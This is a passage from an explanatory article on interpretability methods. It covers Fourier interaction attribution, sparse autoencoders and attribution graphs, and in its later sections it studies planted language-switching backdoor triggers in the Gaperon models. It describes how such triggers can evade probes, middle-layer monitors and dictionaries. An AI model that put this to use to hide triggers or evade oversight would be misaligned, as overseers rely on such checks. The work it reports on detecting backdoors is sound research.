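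Two sets of features collide if, for every group, their overlaps with that group are both even or both odd. SPEX uses eight groups, so 256 masks give 256 sums, and two given sets collide with probability 1/256. If there are 100 large coefficients, each has about a 68% chance of being the only large one in its sum. SPEX repeats the process with three independent choices of groups, which gives each coefficient about a 97% chance of being the only large one in its sum at least once.

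**Shifts.** To identify the dominant coefficient in a sum, SPEX repeats the queries with the same features flipped in every mask. A set's coefficient changes sign only if the set contains an odd number of the flipped features. In the example, flipping feature 3 changes the sign of the x₃ term but not of the x₁x₂ term. Each shift therefore gives one bit of information about the dominant set.

**Decoding.** Flipping one feature at a time would identify every set, but it would take about 769,000 queries for 1,000 features. SPEX instead chooses its shifts using a BCH code, an error-correcting code developed for sending data over noisy channels. The code adds check bits to a message, each recording whether a particular group of message bits contains an odd number of ones. In SPEX, the message is n bits showing which features belong to the set, and the observed signs provide the check bits.

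SPEX cannot read the message bits directly, so it sets them all to 0 and uses the code to correct the errors. Each feature in the set counts as one error, as does each sign that smaller coefficients have flipped. The code can correct up to five errors, so SPEX can identify a set of three features even if two signs are wrong, but a set of five only if every sign is correct.

After finding a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the other sums that contain it, which may leave another large coefficient alone in one of those sums. SPEX repeats this until it finds no new coefficients. For 1,000 features, the whole procedure takes 43,008 queries.

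At this setting, SPEX can't return an interaction among six or more features, because each feature counts as an error and the code can correct only five. Kang and colleagues chose five because most of the interactions they encountered were smaller. The lack of higher-order interactions in SPEX's lists therefore doesn't show that the model has none. The best evidence that it has none is how well the lists predict the model's output.

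An important parity of six features would at least lower R², but none of the tiny Fourier coefficients of a 20-feature AND would stand out in any sum.

### How faithful the summaries are

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. The language model DistilBERT rated film reviews. Llama 3.2 3B answered questions from DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic on a passage, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The table shows R² on random masks for some of the input lengths. The last column gives the R² of the better of two standard single-feature methods, LIME and Banzhaf values.

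| Task | Features in the input | R² of SPEX | R² of single-feature scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

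Interactions improve the predictions. For the longest reviews, SPEX achieved an R² of 0.71 with about 82 coefficients, far fewer than the number of words. But on the longer inputs, a large share of the variance remained unexplained. It could come from high-order interactions, low-order ones that SPEX missed, or many effects too small to detect.

The shortest inputs help distinguish these possibilities, because they had many queries relative to the number of possible masks. Kang and colleagues also fitted summaries that included every interaction up to order 2, 3 or 4. Ma and colleagues' identity implies that, on uniform masks, the increase in R² from one order to the next is roughly the share of variance at the new order. The estimates below apply this to inputs with 8 to 15 features.

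| Order | Film reviews | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 38% |
| 2 | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 4 | 1% | 7% |
| 5 or more | Less than 1% | 16% |

Lack of data can't easily explain the last figure for HotpotQA, because the fit used over 20,000 queries to estimate 1,941 coefficients, the number up to order 4 for 15 sentences. The classifier's average behaviour on short reviews is clearly low-order, but when a language model combines facts from several articles, about a sixth of the variance seems to come from interactions among five or more sentences.

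Even with a score of 1.00 for short reviews, the summary could still have a large error on one mask. The score could be as low as 0.995 before rounding, and a 15-word review has 32,768 masks. If all the remaining error fell on a single mask, such as the full review, the summary could be wrong there by almost 13 standard deviations of the output.

Two other tests depend less on random masks. In one, Kang and colleagues started from the full prompt and removed the features that each summary rated most influential. On DROP and HotpotQA inputs with 32 to 63 features, removing SPEX's choices changed the output more than removing those of any other method. This shows that SPEX finds features that matter near the full prompt, but not that it finds all of them.

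The other test compared SPEX's interactions with the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering HotpotQA questions. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than competing interaction methods did. In one prompt with 128 sentences, its strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators marked a flat set of supporting facts, whereas SPEX produces Boolean interactions, so it is unclear whether people would find those interactions meaningful.

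### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy of interactions

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of queries needed for the same faithfulness by about a factor of ten. Their method has four steps:

1. Query the model on uniformly random masks.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict its outputs. These are small decision trees added one after another, each correcting some of the remaining error.
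3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full list on film reviews and image captions.
4. Refit these coefficients to the data if doing so improves predictions on masks left out of the fit.

The conversion is exact. Suppose a tree splits on feature i, with L as its prediction function when the feature is present and R when it is absent. The tree then computes

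(L + R)/2 + xᵢ(L − R)/2.

Applying this rule at every split gives all the coefficients. A tree of depth d has no interactions above order d. Butler and colleagues allowed trees of depth 3, 5 or unlimited depth, so ProxySPEX can in principle find interactions that SPEX's decoder can't.

Boosted trees work well here because important high-order coefficients usually occur together with lower-order ones. Butler and colleagues tested this by taking the k largest Fourier coefficients for an input, removing one feature at a time from each coefficient's set of features, and checking whether the smaller set was also among the top k. In 20 samples from film reviews and image captions, over 80% of the smaller sets were in the top k.

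This result is limited as evidence about high orders. The coefficients came from SPEX, which the researchers ran until R² exceeded 0.9. With its usual decoder, SPEX could not have returned any coefficient above order five. The comparison would have missed high-order coefficients without lower-order companions.

Second, the hierarchy depends on the parity basis. An AND scores 100% on the direct-subset measure because all subsets of its features have equal Fourier coefficients, but in the AND basis it has no lower-order terms. Since long conjunctions are perfectly hierarchical in Butler and colleagues' sense, finding a hierarchy can't be evidence against long conjunctions.

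Trees can build up a conjunction one feature at a time, but only from examples that contain it. ProxySPEX samples masks uniformly, so a 20-feature trigger almost never appears in them. Trees also have trouble with high-order interactions when there are no lower-order interactions among the same features. When Butler and colleagues simulated a sum of ten parities, each over five randomly chosen features, the boosted trees performed poorly.

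ProxySHAP, a 2026 successor to ProxySPEX, keeps the tree model but computes the desired interaction scores directly from it. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) explains that ProxySPEX first shortens its list of Fourier coefficients. Keeping more of them brings its scores closer to ProxySHAP's but takes much more computation. In the comparison, only KernelSHAP-IQ was more accurate than ProxySHAP, and only with enough queries. These tests compare how well the methods estimate interaction scores, so they don't independently confirm that language models are low-order.

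The language models in the systematic tests are also small by current standards, with at most about eight billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini appears only in a case study. Larger models may use more complex interactions, particularly on tasks that require combining many pieces of information. Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX inside a model, using attention heads as the features instead of parts of the input.

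### What masking changes

All these measurements replace parts of an input with placeholders that mark them as absent. A text with placeholders for about half its words looks very different from ordinary text, and the model may process it differently. A high R² on such texts therefore doesn't show that the summary describes the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

Random masks also rarely resemble the original prompt. If a prompt has 100 features and each stays with probability one half, only about four masks in 100,000 keep 70 or more. A test set of 10,000 masks will probably include none of these. For 1,000 features, more than 99.8% of masks keep between 450 and 550. On long inputs, faithfulness therefore measures behaviour almost entirely on texts with about half their features removed.

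This also affects comparisons between methods. SHAP scores are estimated mainly from nearly full and nearly empty masks. On the longest reviews they had an R² of −17, so they predict the model's output on half-masked reviews very poorly, but this R² doesn't measure how well they describe the model near the full text.

The measured interactions also depend on what replaces the masked parts of an input. Kang and colleagues replaced words with a marker for unknown words and blurred parts of images, while Zhang and colleagues replaced each masked word's internal vector with a fixed one. Ren and colleagues noted in 2021 that the sparsity of interactions depends partly on this replacement, called the baseline, and that the best choice was an open problem. They proposed adjusting the baselines to shorten the list of interactions. The shorter list still matches the model's output exactly on every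 masked input.

The list of interactions depends on the baseline, the value that stands for an absent feature. Suppose a network multiplies two numbers, both equal to 1 in the original input. If the baseline is 0, the output is 1 when both numbers are present and 0 otherwise, so the only term is an AND with coefficient 1. If the baseline is −1, the same network outputs 1 when both or neither are present and −1 when only one is. The list then has a constant of 1, a term of −2 for each number, and an AND with coefficient 4.

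The value function can also hide differences in behaviour. For written answers, Kang and colleagues measured how probable the model's original answer remained after masking. If removing a few words made an assistant switch from English to French, this score would fall, but it could fall by the same amount if the removal simply confused the model. To detect a particular behaviour, an analyst needs a score for that behaviour, such as the probability of a French reply.

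## Does looking at internal features remove the problem?

Most of these measurements treat pieces of the input as features. But a network also has internal features, and a single one may combine many words. Describing the model in terms of that feature turns a high-order interaction among words into the effect of one feature, which a sparse summary can easily include.

### The same rule at different orders

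Suppose that the French-replying assistant has a trigger of ten words, and that one of its neurons computes

h = max(0, z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₀ − 9).

Suppose an internal feature h is 1 when all ten trigger words are present and 0 otherwise. If the log-odds of a French reply average −4 without the trigger, and the trigger adds 5, the average log-odds are −4 + 5h. The trigger's effect is an order-10 interaction among the words, and the best pairwise summary predicts 5.5% of it on a triggered prompt. The same effect is first-order in h, so a summary with one term describes it exactly.

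The trigger's effect is also much easier to see in the variance. When an analyst masks the words of a triggered prompt uniformly, the effect contributes about 0.024 to the variance of the log-odds. When the analyst instead switches h off in half of the trials, the effect contributes 6.25, so no summary that left it out could have a high R².

Intermediate orders are also possible. The network might use one neuron for five of the words and another for the other five, and reply in French only when both are active. The rule then has order 2 in terms of those neurons, but order 10 in an earlier layer where each word has its own direction.

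At the other extreme, an analyst could treat the log-odds as a feature. Every behaviour would then be first-order, but the explanation would only be that the assistant replies in French when it is likely to do so. A low order is therefore informative only if the analyst can find out independently what each feature means. Zhang and Wang (2026) make a related argument in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, that an explanation can correctly attribute an output to certain units and still mean nothing to people because the units are the wrong ones.

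Using internal features therefore divides the problem in two. The analyst has to learn how the features combine to produce the output and what activates each one. In the example, the combination is trivial, but learning what activates h still requires finding the ten words.

Real neurons are rarely as tidy as h, since a network usually represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. This is why analysts use SAEs, which approximate the activations at one layer, written as a vector x, by

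x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its activity, and b is a constant. Only a few of the activities are non-zero on any input. The formula is a plain sum, but the later layers of the network can still combine the features in non-additive ways.

### How the effects of SAE features combine

Ma and colleagues measured how close the effects of SAE features are to additive. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one position in the text. They removed the contributions of a random subset of these features, left the rest of the activation unchanged, and ran the remaining layers. They did this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets per prompt, fitted summaries to 256 of the results, and tested the summaries on the other 128.

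Their SAE additivity residual, SAR_r, is 1 − R² for the best summary of order r. If each feature stays with probability p, it equals

SAR_r = (1/V) · Σ [p(1 − p)]^|B| · (average of Δ_B)²,

where the sum runs over all sets B of more than r features and V is the variance of the output. Δ_B is the joint effect of the features in B, calculated like a Harsanyi coefficient but with some of the other features present. The average is over random choices of which other features stay. For an AND of two features and p = 1/2, the formula gives SAR₁ = 1/3, which matches the earlier R² of 2/3.

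The main experiments used p = 1/2 and covered three language models with four to eight billion parameters and six tasks, including copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and recalling a fact. At layers about two thirds to three quarters of the way through the models, the median first-order residual was between 1.5% and 8%, so the effects of individual features were nearly additive.

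The remaining layers may have been nearly linear for changes of this size, in which case any set of directions would have done well. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that had the same total and spanned the same space. The SAE features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and task, though some of the differences were very small.

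| Model and task | Residual with SAE features | Residual with mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, subject–verb agreement | 2.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 6.3% | 17.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, identifying an indirect object | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B, comparing numbers | 6.5% | 6.6% |

The residual also depends on the layer. For copying in Mistral 7B, it fell from 18% at layer 8 to 2% at layer 24. Residuals fell between early and late layers in eight of nine such comparisons, but they also fell in eight of nine for the random mixtures. Part of the decrease therefore comes from having less computation left after a later layer. If the remaining computation were linear on the tested activations, the effects of any features would add up exactly.

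Adding pairs improved the summaries further. Ma and colleagues ranked the tested subsets by predicted output and compared that ranking with the true one. With pairs, the average correlation rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Replacing the pairs with the same number of randomly chosen third-order terms gave worse results in all 18 settings.

The summaries fit much worse when the researchers added directions instead of removing them. They added 16 published steering directions in various combinations at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions. Other researchers had selected these directions because their activity correlated with correct answers. A first-order summary left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, and a pairwise summary left 39%.

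That 39% may not all come from interactions among three or more directions, because these figures also include errors from fitting 137 coefficients to 512 combinations. On law questions alone, adding pairs raised the measured residual from 77% to 93%, even though adding terms to a summary can never raise the true residual. Still, the steering result shows that a low residual for the features active on a prompt doesn't guarantee a low residual for every way of combining features.

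In the main experiments, if ten of the 16 features mattered only together, an average of only 0.4 subsets out of 384 would include all ten. A sample of uniform masks can therefore miss a conjunction of internal features as easily as a conjunction of words.

The 16 most active features may not be the ones that matter, either. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to about 300 features active at each position. They asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five that did most to produce the answer "Sacramento", but they ranked only 97th and 70th by activity. Including more features would help, but tends to raise the residual. In one test by Ma and colleagues, the residual rose from 4.6% with six features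 to 8.7% with 20.

### Dictionaries with interaction terms

An SAE can represent a compound concept either with a feature of its own or with several simpler features. *PolySAE* makes the second option more expressive. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, illustrate the problem with "Starbucks". In an ordinary SAE, the sum of a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature looks the same whether the text names the company or merely mentions stars and coffee. Their dictionary adds terms for products of activities:

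x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + Σ fᵢfⱼdᵢⱼ + Σ fᵢfⱼfₖdᵢⱼₖ.

When "star" and "coffee" are active together, the pair can contribute a direction of its own.

With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. Koromilas and colleagues therefore compress the feature activities into a few weighted sums, often 64, and square or cube each sum. Squaring a sum multiplies pairs of features together, so (af₁ + cf₂)² contains the term 2ac·f₁f₂. For GPT-2, a small model, this adds only about 3% to the number of parameters.

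They tested the method on four models with up to two billion parameters. Reconstruction was about as good as with ordinary SAEs. When they classified texts using only the most informative feature, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by about eight points out of 100. The strength of a learned pair had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often its two features occurred together, whereas the correlation for the covariance of features in an ordinary SAE was 0.82. The pair terms therefore capture something other than frequency. But not all of them are easy to interpret. GPT-4o mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs, and 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1 for matching the concept that their two features suggest.

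These terms describe how the network's activations are built, while Ma and colleagues measure how features affect the output. A dictionary with pairs and triples could still miss an interaction that arises only in later layers. It also stops at order 3, so it would need a dedicated feature, or several intermediate ones, to represent a ten-word conjunction.

*PolySAE* also shows that keeping the order low can conflict with keeping features simple. Giving "Starbucks" its own feature makes it first-order, while splitting it into "star" and "coffee" makes each part easier to understand but raises the order to 2. The argument that internal features solve the problem therefore depends on the dictionary having compound features, because the more a dictionary breaks concepts into simple parts, the more interactions a summary must list.

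### What attribution graphs hold fixed

Ma and colleagues treat everything after one layer as a black box. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues instead follow the computation from feature to feature through the whole model. They train a dictionary whose sparse features stand in for the network's MLP layers, which process each position of the text separately. They then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, in which each edge shows how much one active feature contributes to another or to the output.

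To make the contributions to each feature add up, the attribution-graph method fixes two things at the values recorded on the prompt being studied: the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from one position to another, and the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide the activations. The input to each feature is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Since this additivity comes from the method, a graph can't be evidence that features combine additively in the model itself.

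A graph could still be very useful on a triggered prompt. If the dictionary contained a feature equivalent to h, the graph would show ten equal edges leading into it, and their total would be just above the feature's threshold. An analyst could see from a single prompt that all ten words are necessary, without sampling any masks. On an untriggered prompt, the feature would be inactive, so the graph would leave it out.

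The condition would also be missing from the graph if it worked through attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step determined the attention pattern, which the graph didn't explain. Similarly, if ten words caused an attention head to copy information from a different position, the graph would show what the head copied but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between features.

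Graphs can also fail because the dictionary doesn't fully reconstruct the activations. Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part back as error nodes, which have effects but no explanation. In one test, they disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what led to the refusal. They point out that a dictionary is likely to do badly on such a prompt because it is far from typical text. Prompts that contain a rare trigger may be unusual in the same way.

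### Why training favours common features

All of these methods need the dictionary to contain features for the trigger. Whether it does depends on what the training of an SAE rewards. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (total activity of the features),

where the first part is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out what this implies in a simple case. Suppose that each concept has a direction of length 1, that these directions are perpendicular, and that concept i is present at a fraction pᵢ of positions.

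1. If the dictionary has no feature for concept i, the reconstruction misses a vector of length 1 whenever the concept is present. This adds pᵢ to the average loss.
2. If the dictionary has such a feature, the error disappears but the penalty λ applies whenever the feature is active. This adds λpᵢ.
3. The feature therefore reduces the loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), which is proportional to how common the concept is.

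If every concept's direction has length 1, a dictionary with room for N features minimises the loss by covering the N most common concepts. More generally, when the penalty is small, covering a concept lowers the loss by about pᵢa², where pᵢ is how often the concept occurs and a is the length of its direction. A condition that holds at one position in a billion would therefore need a direction about 32 times as long to lower the loss as much as a condition that holds at one position in a million.

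This loss doesn't include the model's output. It gives a short direction that switches the reply from English to French no more weight than a direction of the same length and frequency that has no effect on the reply. Ma and colleagues also found that reconstruction is a poor guide to behaviour. Among six SAEs for the same layer of a small Gemma model, those with larger reconstruction errors were not noticeably worse at predicting the output from individual feature effects.

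A long conjunction can easily be too rare for any dictionary to learn a feature for it. Ten words that each appear independently in a tenth of texts occur together in one text in ten billion. If they never occur together in the SAE's training data, a feature for the conjunction does not reduce the training loss. An analyst who already has prompts that contain the trigger can add them to the training data to make the conjunction common, but then the trigger is no longer hidden.

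An SAE may also miss rare concepts when a common concept needs more than one direction. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle. An SAE can keep improving its approximation of the circle by adding features along it, which leaves fewer features for rare concepts. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues with one such common concept, a dictionary with 100 million features covered only three million concepts. They leave open whether this happens in real models, and in some of their tests extra features soon stopped helping.

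### What dictionaries omit or merge

Evidence from a large model fits this account. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. That SAE had 34 million features, of which about 12 million were active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). Among the several hundred chemical elements, cities, animals and foods they then checked, a concept had about a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the training data was slightly below one divided by the number of active features. By this rule, representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take an SAE with about a billion active features.

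Templeton and colleagues caution that a concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The concept is then represented by an interaction between features, and a trigger represented this way might require many features at once.

Experiments with artificial activations can test directly for omissions, because the researchers know the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 known directions, some thousands of times as common as others. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK,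 recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

These failures have causes besides rarity. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types still recovered almost none. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used artificial features that were also correlated and arranged in hierarchies, as "dog" is a kind of "animal". No type of SAE recovered them perfectly, and the type that recovered them best had relatively poor reconstruction. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is complete.

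Dictionaries can also merge features. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that if two features always occur together in the data, an SAE cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. If the ten trigger words appeared in the SAE's training data only as a group, the dictionary might have one feature for the whole group. That would make the trigger first-order, but the feature alone would not show whether the model needs all ten words or just one.

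The opposite error is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases a general one would cover. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". An analyst who labels it "U.S. cities" would see it inactive on a text that mentions only New York and wrongly conclude that the text mentions no U.S. city.

Even a feature that responds to the trigger may have a misleading label. Analysts often ask a language model to describe a feature from examples that activate it strongly, then test the description on other text. Zhang and Wang consider a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens would contain no active example about 99% of the time, so it would rarely reveal that a description mentioning only Socrates was incomplete. If a trigger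 activated the same feature as a more common concept, the label would probably describe only that concept.

How a dictionary represents a trigger determines what Ma and colleagues' method would reveal about it. The table assumes that an analyst has a triggered prompt, that any features for the trigger are among the 16 selected, and that the trigger adds 5 to the log-odds only if all of those features are kept.

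| Features that represent the trigger | Masks out of 384 with the effect | Part of the effect that the best pairwise summary predicts on the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One | 192 | 100% |
| Four | 24 | 69% |
| Ten | 0.4 | 5.5% |
| None | 384 | 100%, but as part of the constant |

The last row is the most misleading. If the dictionary misses the trigger completely, the trigger's direction falls in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Ma and colleagues keep that part fixed so that the full set of features reproduces the original activation. The trigger then adds 5 on every mask, so it contributes nothing to the variance. A first-order summary could have a residual of zero without attributing the French reply to any feature.

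The only sign would be an average log-odds of about 1 instead of −4, which an analyst would notice only by comparing the prompt with similar ones. French is common in ordinary text, so the dictionary would very likely have a feature for it. At a late enough layer, that feature might be active on the triggered prompt. It would show that the assistant was about to reply in French, but not which words had caused it.

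## What do planted triggers look like inside a language model?

An SAE might represent a trigger with one feature, several features or none. To find out which, researchers need a model whose trigger they already know. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a suite of three French-English language models, with roughly 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, all trained with two harmless triggers of three Latin words each. After one trigger, the models continue an English text in French, which closely resembles the behaviour of the French-replying assistant. After the other, they continue it in German.

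Each text containing a trigger appeared only once in the trillions of tokens of training data. The developers tested the triggers on 1,000 new English documents. The French trigger worked 91.2% of the time in the smallest model, 98.9% in the 8B model and 99.3% in the 24B model. The German trigger's success rates were within two percentage points of these.

The three words of the French trigger make up nine tokens in the 8B model. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) rearranged the words and found that five of the six orders worked at least 96% of the time, while the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. When they shuffled the nine tokens across the words, French tokens outscored English ones on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. The trigger therefore depends on having the right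 tokens in order within each word, and the order of the words matters much less.

These tests never remove a word, so they don't show that all three words are necessary. If they are, the order of the interaction depends on whether the analyst treats words or tokens as features. With words, the trigger is an AND of three features. A uniformly random mask keeps all three with probability 1/8, and the best pairwise summary predicts 87.5% of the trigger's effect on the triggered prompt. With tokens, the trigger is an AND of nine features, the probability of keeping them all falls to 1/512, and the best pairwise summary predicts 9% of the effect.

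### Which attention heads carry the trigger?

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the trigger uses the same attention heads as ordinary French or German. It uses activation patching, which copies one component's activation from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the output.

The researchers started with 1,000 English passages and wrote ten fake triggers for each language, all Latin sequences as long as the real one. To find the heads that carry the trigger, they ran the model with a fake trigger and replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger. They then measured how much more probable the first token of the French or German continuation became. To find the heads that carry ordinary language identity, they used no triggers and copied activations from runs with a French or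 German context into runs with an English one.

The researchers compared the top ten heads from each search. In the 8B model, the two lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Across all models and both languages, the overlap ranged from three to six heads. Two random lists of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. The model also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which had no triggers, so it probably didn't develop these heads because of the triggers.

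Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers work through the model's existing language components instead of separate ones. This makes the behaviour easier to see inside the model but doesn't reveal what sets it off. An overseer who monitored the shared attention heads would see them respond whenever the model was about to write French, whether or not a trigger was the cause. The search also required the real trigger, so it couldn't have found an unknown one.

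Removing the common heads made German continuations less predictable for the model, both with the trigger and in ordinary German contexts. It made almost no difference for French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models other ways to produce it.

### The path through the 8B model

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8B model, numbered 0 to 31. They replaced the trigger's tokens with random noise, restored one component at a time from an intact run, and measured how far the model's preference for French tokens over English ones recovered. They describe three stages:

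1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads collect information from the trigger's tokens at the position of its last token.
2. The signal stays at this position through the middle layers. It is part of the residual stream, the running total of activations to which every layer adds.
3. In the last layer, the MLP turns the signal into a preference for French words. Restoring this MLP alone recovers about 62% of the effect.

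No single head in the first stage recovers more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten most important heads together recover 20–25%. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that different heads handle different words and that their contributions add up.

But restoring one head at a time can't show whether the heads' effects add up or appear only when the heads work together. If the switch required ten heads at once, restoring any one of them in a corrupted run would recover nothing, while removing any one from an intact run would eliminate the whole effect. If the ten contributions were equal and additive, either test would change the output by a tenth of the full effect. The small effects could therefore also come from heads that only work together. Varying many heads at once, as ProxySPEX can, would help to distinguish these two cases.

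The second stage could matter most for oversight, because a monitor that looked for French in the middle layers would have missed the trigger. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read the activations at one layer, to tell French text from English. On triggered prompts, the probes classified the text as English throughout layers 17 to 26 and as French again at the last layer. The trigger's signal must still have been present in those middle layers, because corrupting the activation at the trigger's last position stopped the language switch at every layer tested.

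Kulumba and colleagues say the signal travels in a subspace perpendicular to the direction that normally separates French from English. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence that the probes fail. They estimated the direction from 30 pairs of sentences, and after layer 5 the pairs gave inconsistent directions. They acknowledge that this leaves no stable direction for the signal to be perpendicular to. The probes may also have learned to recognise the language of the text so far, whereas the trigger determines the language of the text that follows.

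In the final layer, the next word depends only on the activation at the last position, so corrupting that activation would disrupt any behaviour. The result is more informative for earlier layers, because later layers could in principle have attended to the trigger's words again. But corrupting the last position also harms the model's ordinary abilities, so it isn't a clean way to remove the trigger.

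### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for smaller units than a whole position. They trained SAEs on the 1B and 8B models and searched for features in three steps:

1. **Detection.** They compared each feature's activity on the last token of 5,000 triggered prompts with its activity on ordinary text and translation requests. The translation requests helped to exclude features that respond to any change of language.
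2. **Removal.** They replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, set up to ten of the best detectors to zero, and measured how much less often the model switched language.
3. **Addition.** They added one feature's direction to prompts without a trigger and measured how often the model switched.

The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, using SAEs trained on data in which about 1% of examples contained the triggers. A feature that was active on every triggered prompt and on none of the comparison texts would have an F1 of 1.

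| Activations and language | Best F1 | Switches after adding one feature | Fall in switches after removing up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, French | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| MLP, French | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| Residual stream, French | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| Attention, German | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| MLP, German | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| Residual stream, German | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

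Every kind of activation contained a nearly perfect detector, but only features in the residual stream had much control over the behaviour. In the best French case, removing such a feature lowered the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. An attention feature at layer 15 can be a good detector without much control because removing it changes only what that layer adds to the residual stream, which already contains the signal from earlier layers.

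Features in the last layer had the opposite limitation of coming too late. They reflected the choice of French, but removing them did not reduce the share of French continuations, which was 71% before and 77% after.

### One feature or a combination?

Removing the single best feature reduced French continuations by 67 percentage points, while removing the whole group reduced them by 79. For German, the figures were 90 and 92. Antoun and colleagues conclude that their main result doesn't depend on a widely distributed set of features.

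But removal alone can't show that one feature is responsible. If ten features formed a strict AND, removing any one would have the same effect as removing all ten. Adding a feature is a more useful test, because one member of an AND shouldn't produce the behaviour by itself. In French, adding one feature switched 89% of prompts, which suggests a nearly first-order effect. In German, removing one feature almost stopped the switch but adding one never caused it, as would happen if the switch required a conjunction of features.

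Antoun and colleagues suggest instead that the model saw too little German for a single feature to make it start writing in German. Another of their results complicates this explanation, because an SAE trained without any triggers contained a feature that switched the model's output to German on 93% of ordinary prompts.

The best French result and one of the best German results came from the same SAE, and the same feature in it was the best detector of both triggers. Whether this feature is active therefore can't determine which language the model uses. That must depend on how strongly the feature activates, on other features, or on later layers that process the trigger's words again.

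The results also depended on the SAE. One with four times as many features had a different best detector for each trigger. Removing its candidate features still reduced French continuations by 61 points, but adding one produced French on only 4% of prompts. These SAEs also had a target average of about one active feature per position, which favours single-feature descriptions. With a target of five, the detectors were just as good, but the SAE's reconstruction stopped the switch to French even before the researchers removed any features.

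The results also support the argument that dictionaries favour common features. Triggers appeared in about 1% of the training examples for the SAEs above, but in only about 0.02% of those for another set. With the rarer triggers, the largest fall in French continuations at layer 15 was 38 points instead of 79, and the best French detector at layer 26 had an F1 of 0.30 instead of 0.87. An analyst who did not suspect a trigger would have a far smaller share of triggered examples than 0.02%.

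The SAEs trained without triggers came closest to the situation of someone searching without knowing the condition. Some of their features could switch the model's language. But at layer 15, reconstructions from the SAEs that did this best lowered the French trigger's success rate to 16% and the German trigger's to zero. These SAEs had learned features for writing in French and German but had lost much of the signal from the triggers.

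Even this test wasn't completely blind, because Antoun and colleagues still used triggered prompts to choose which features to examine.

### Where the studies seem to conflict

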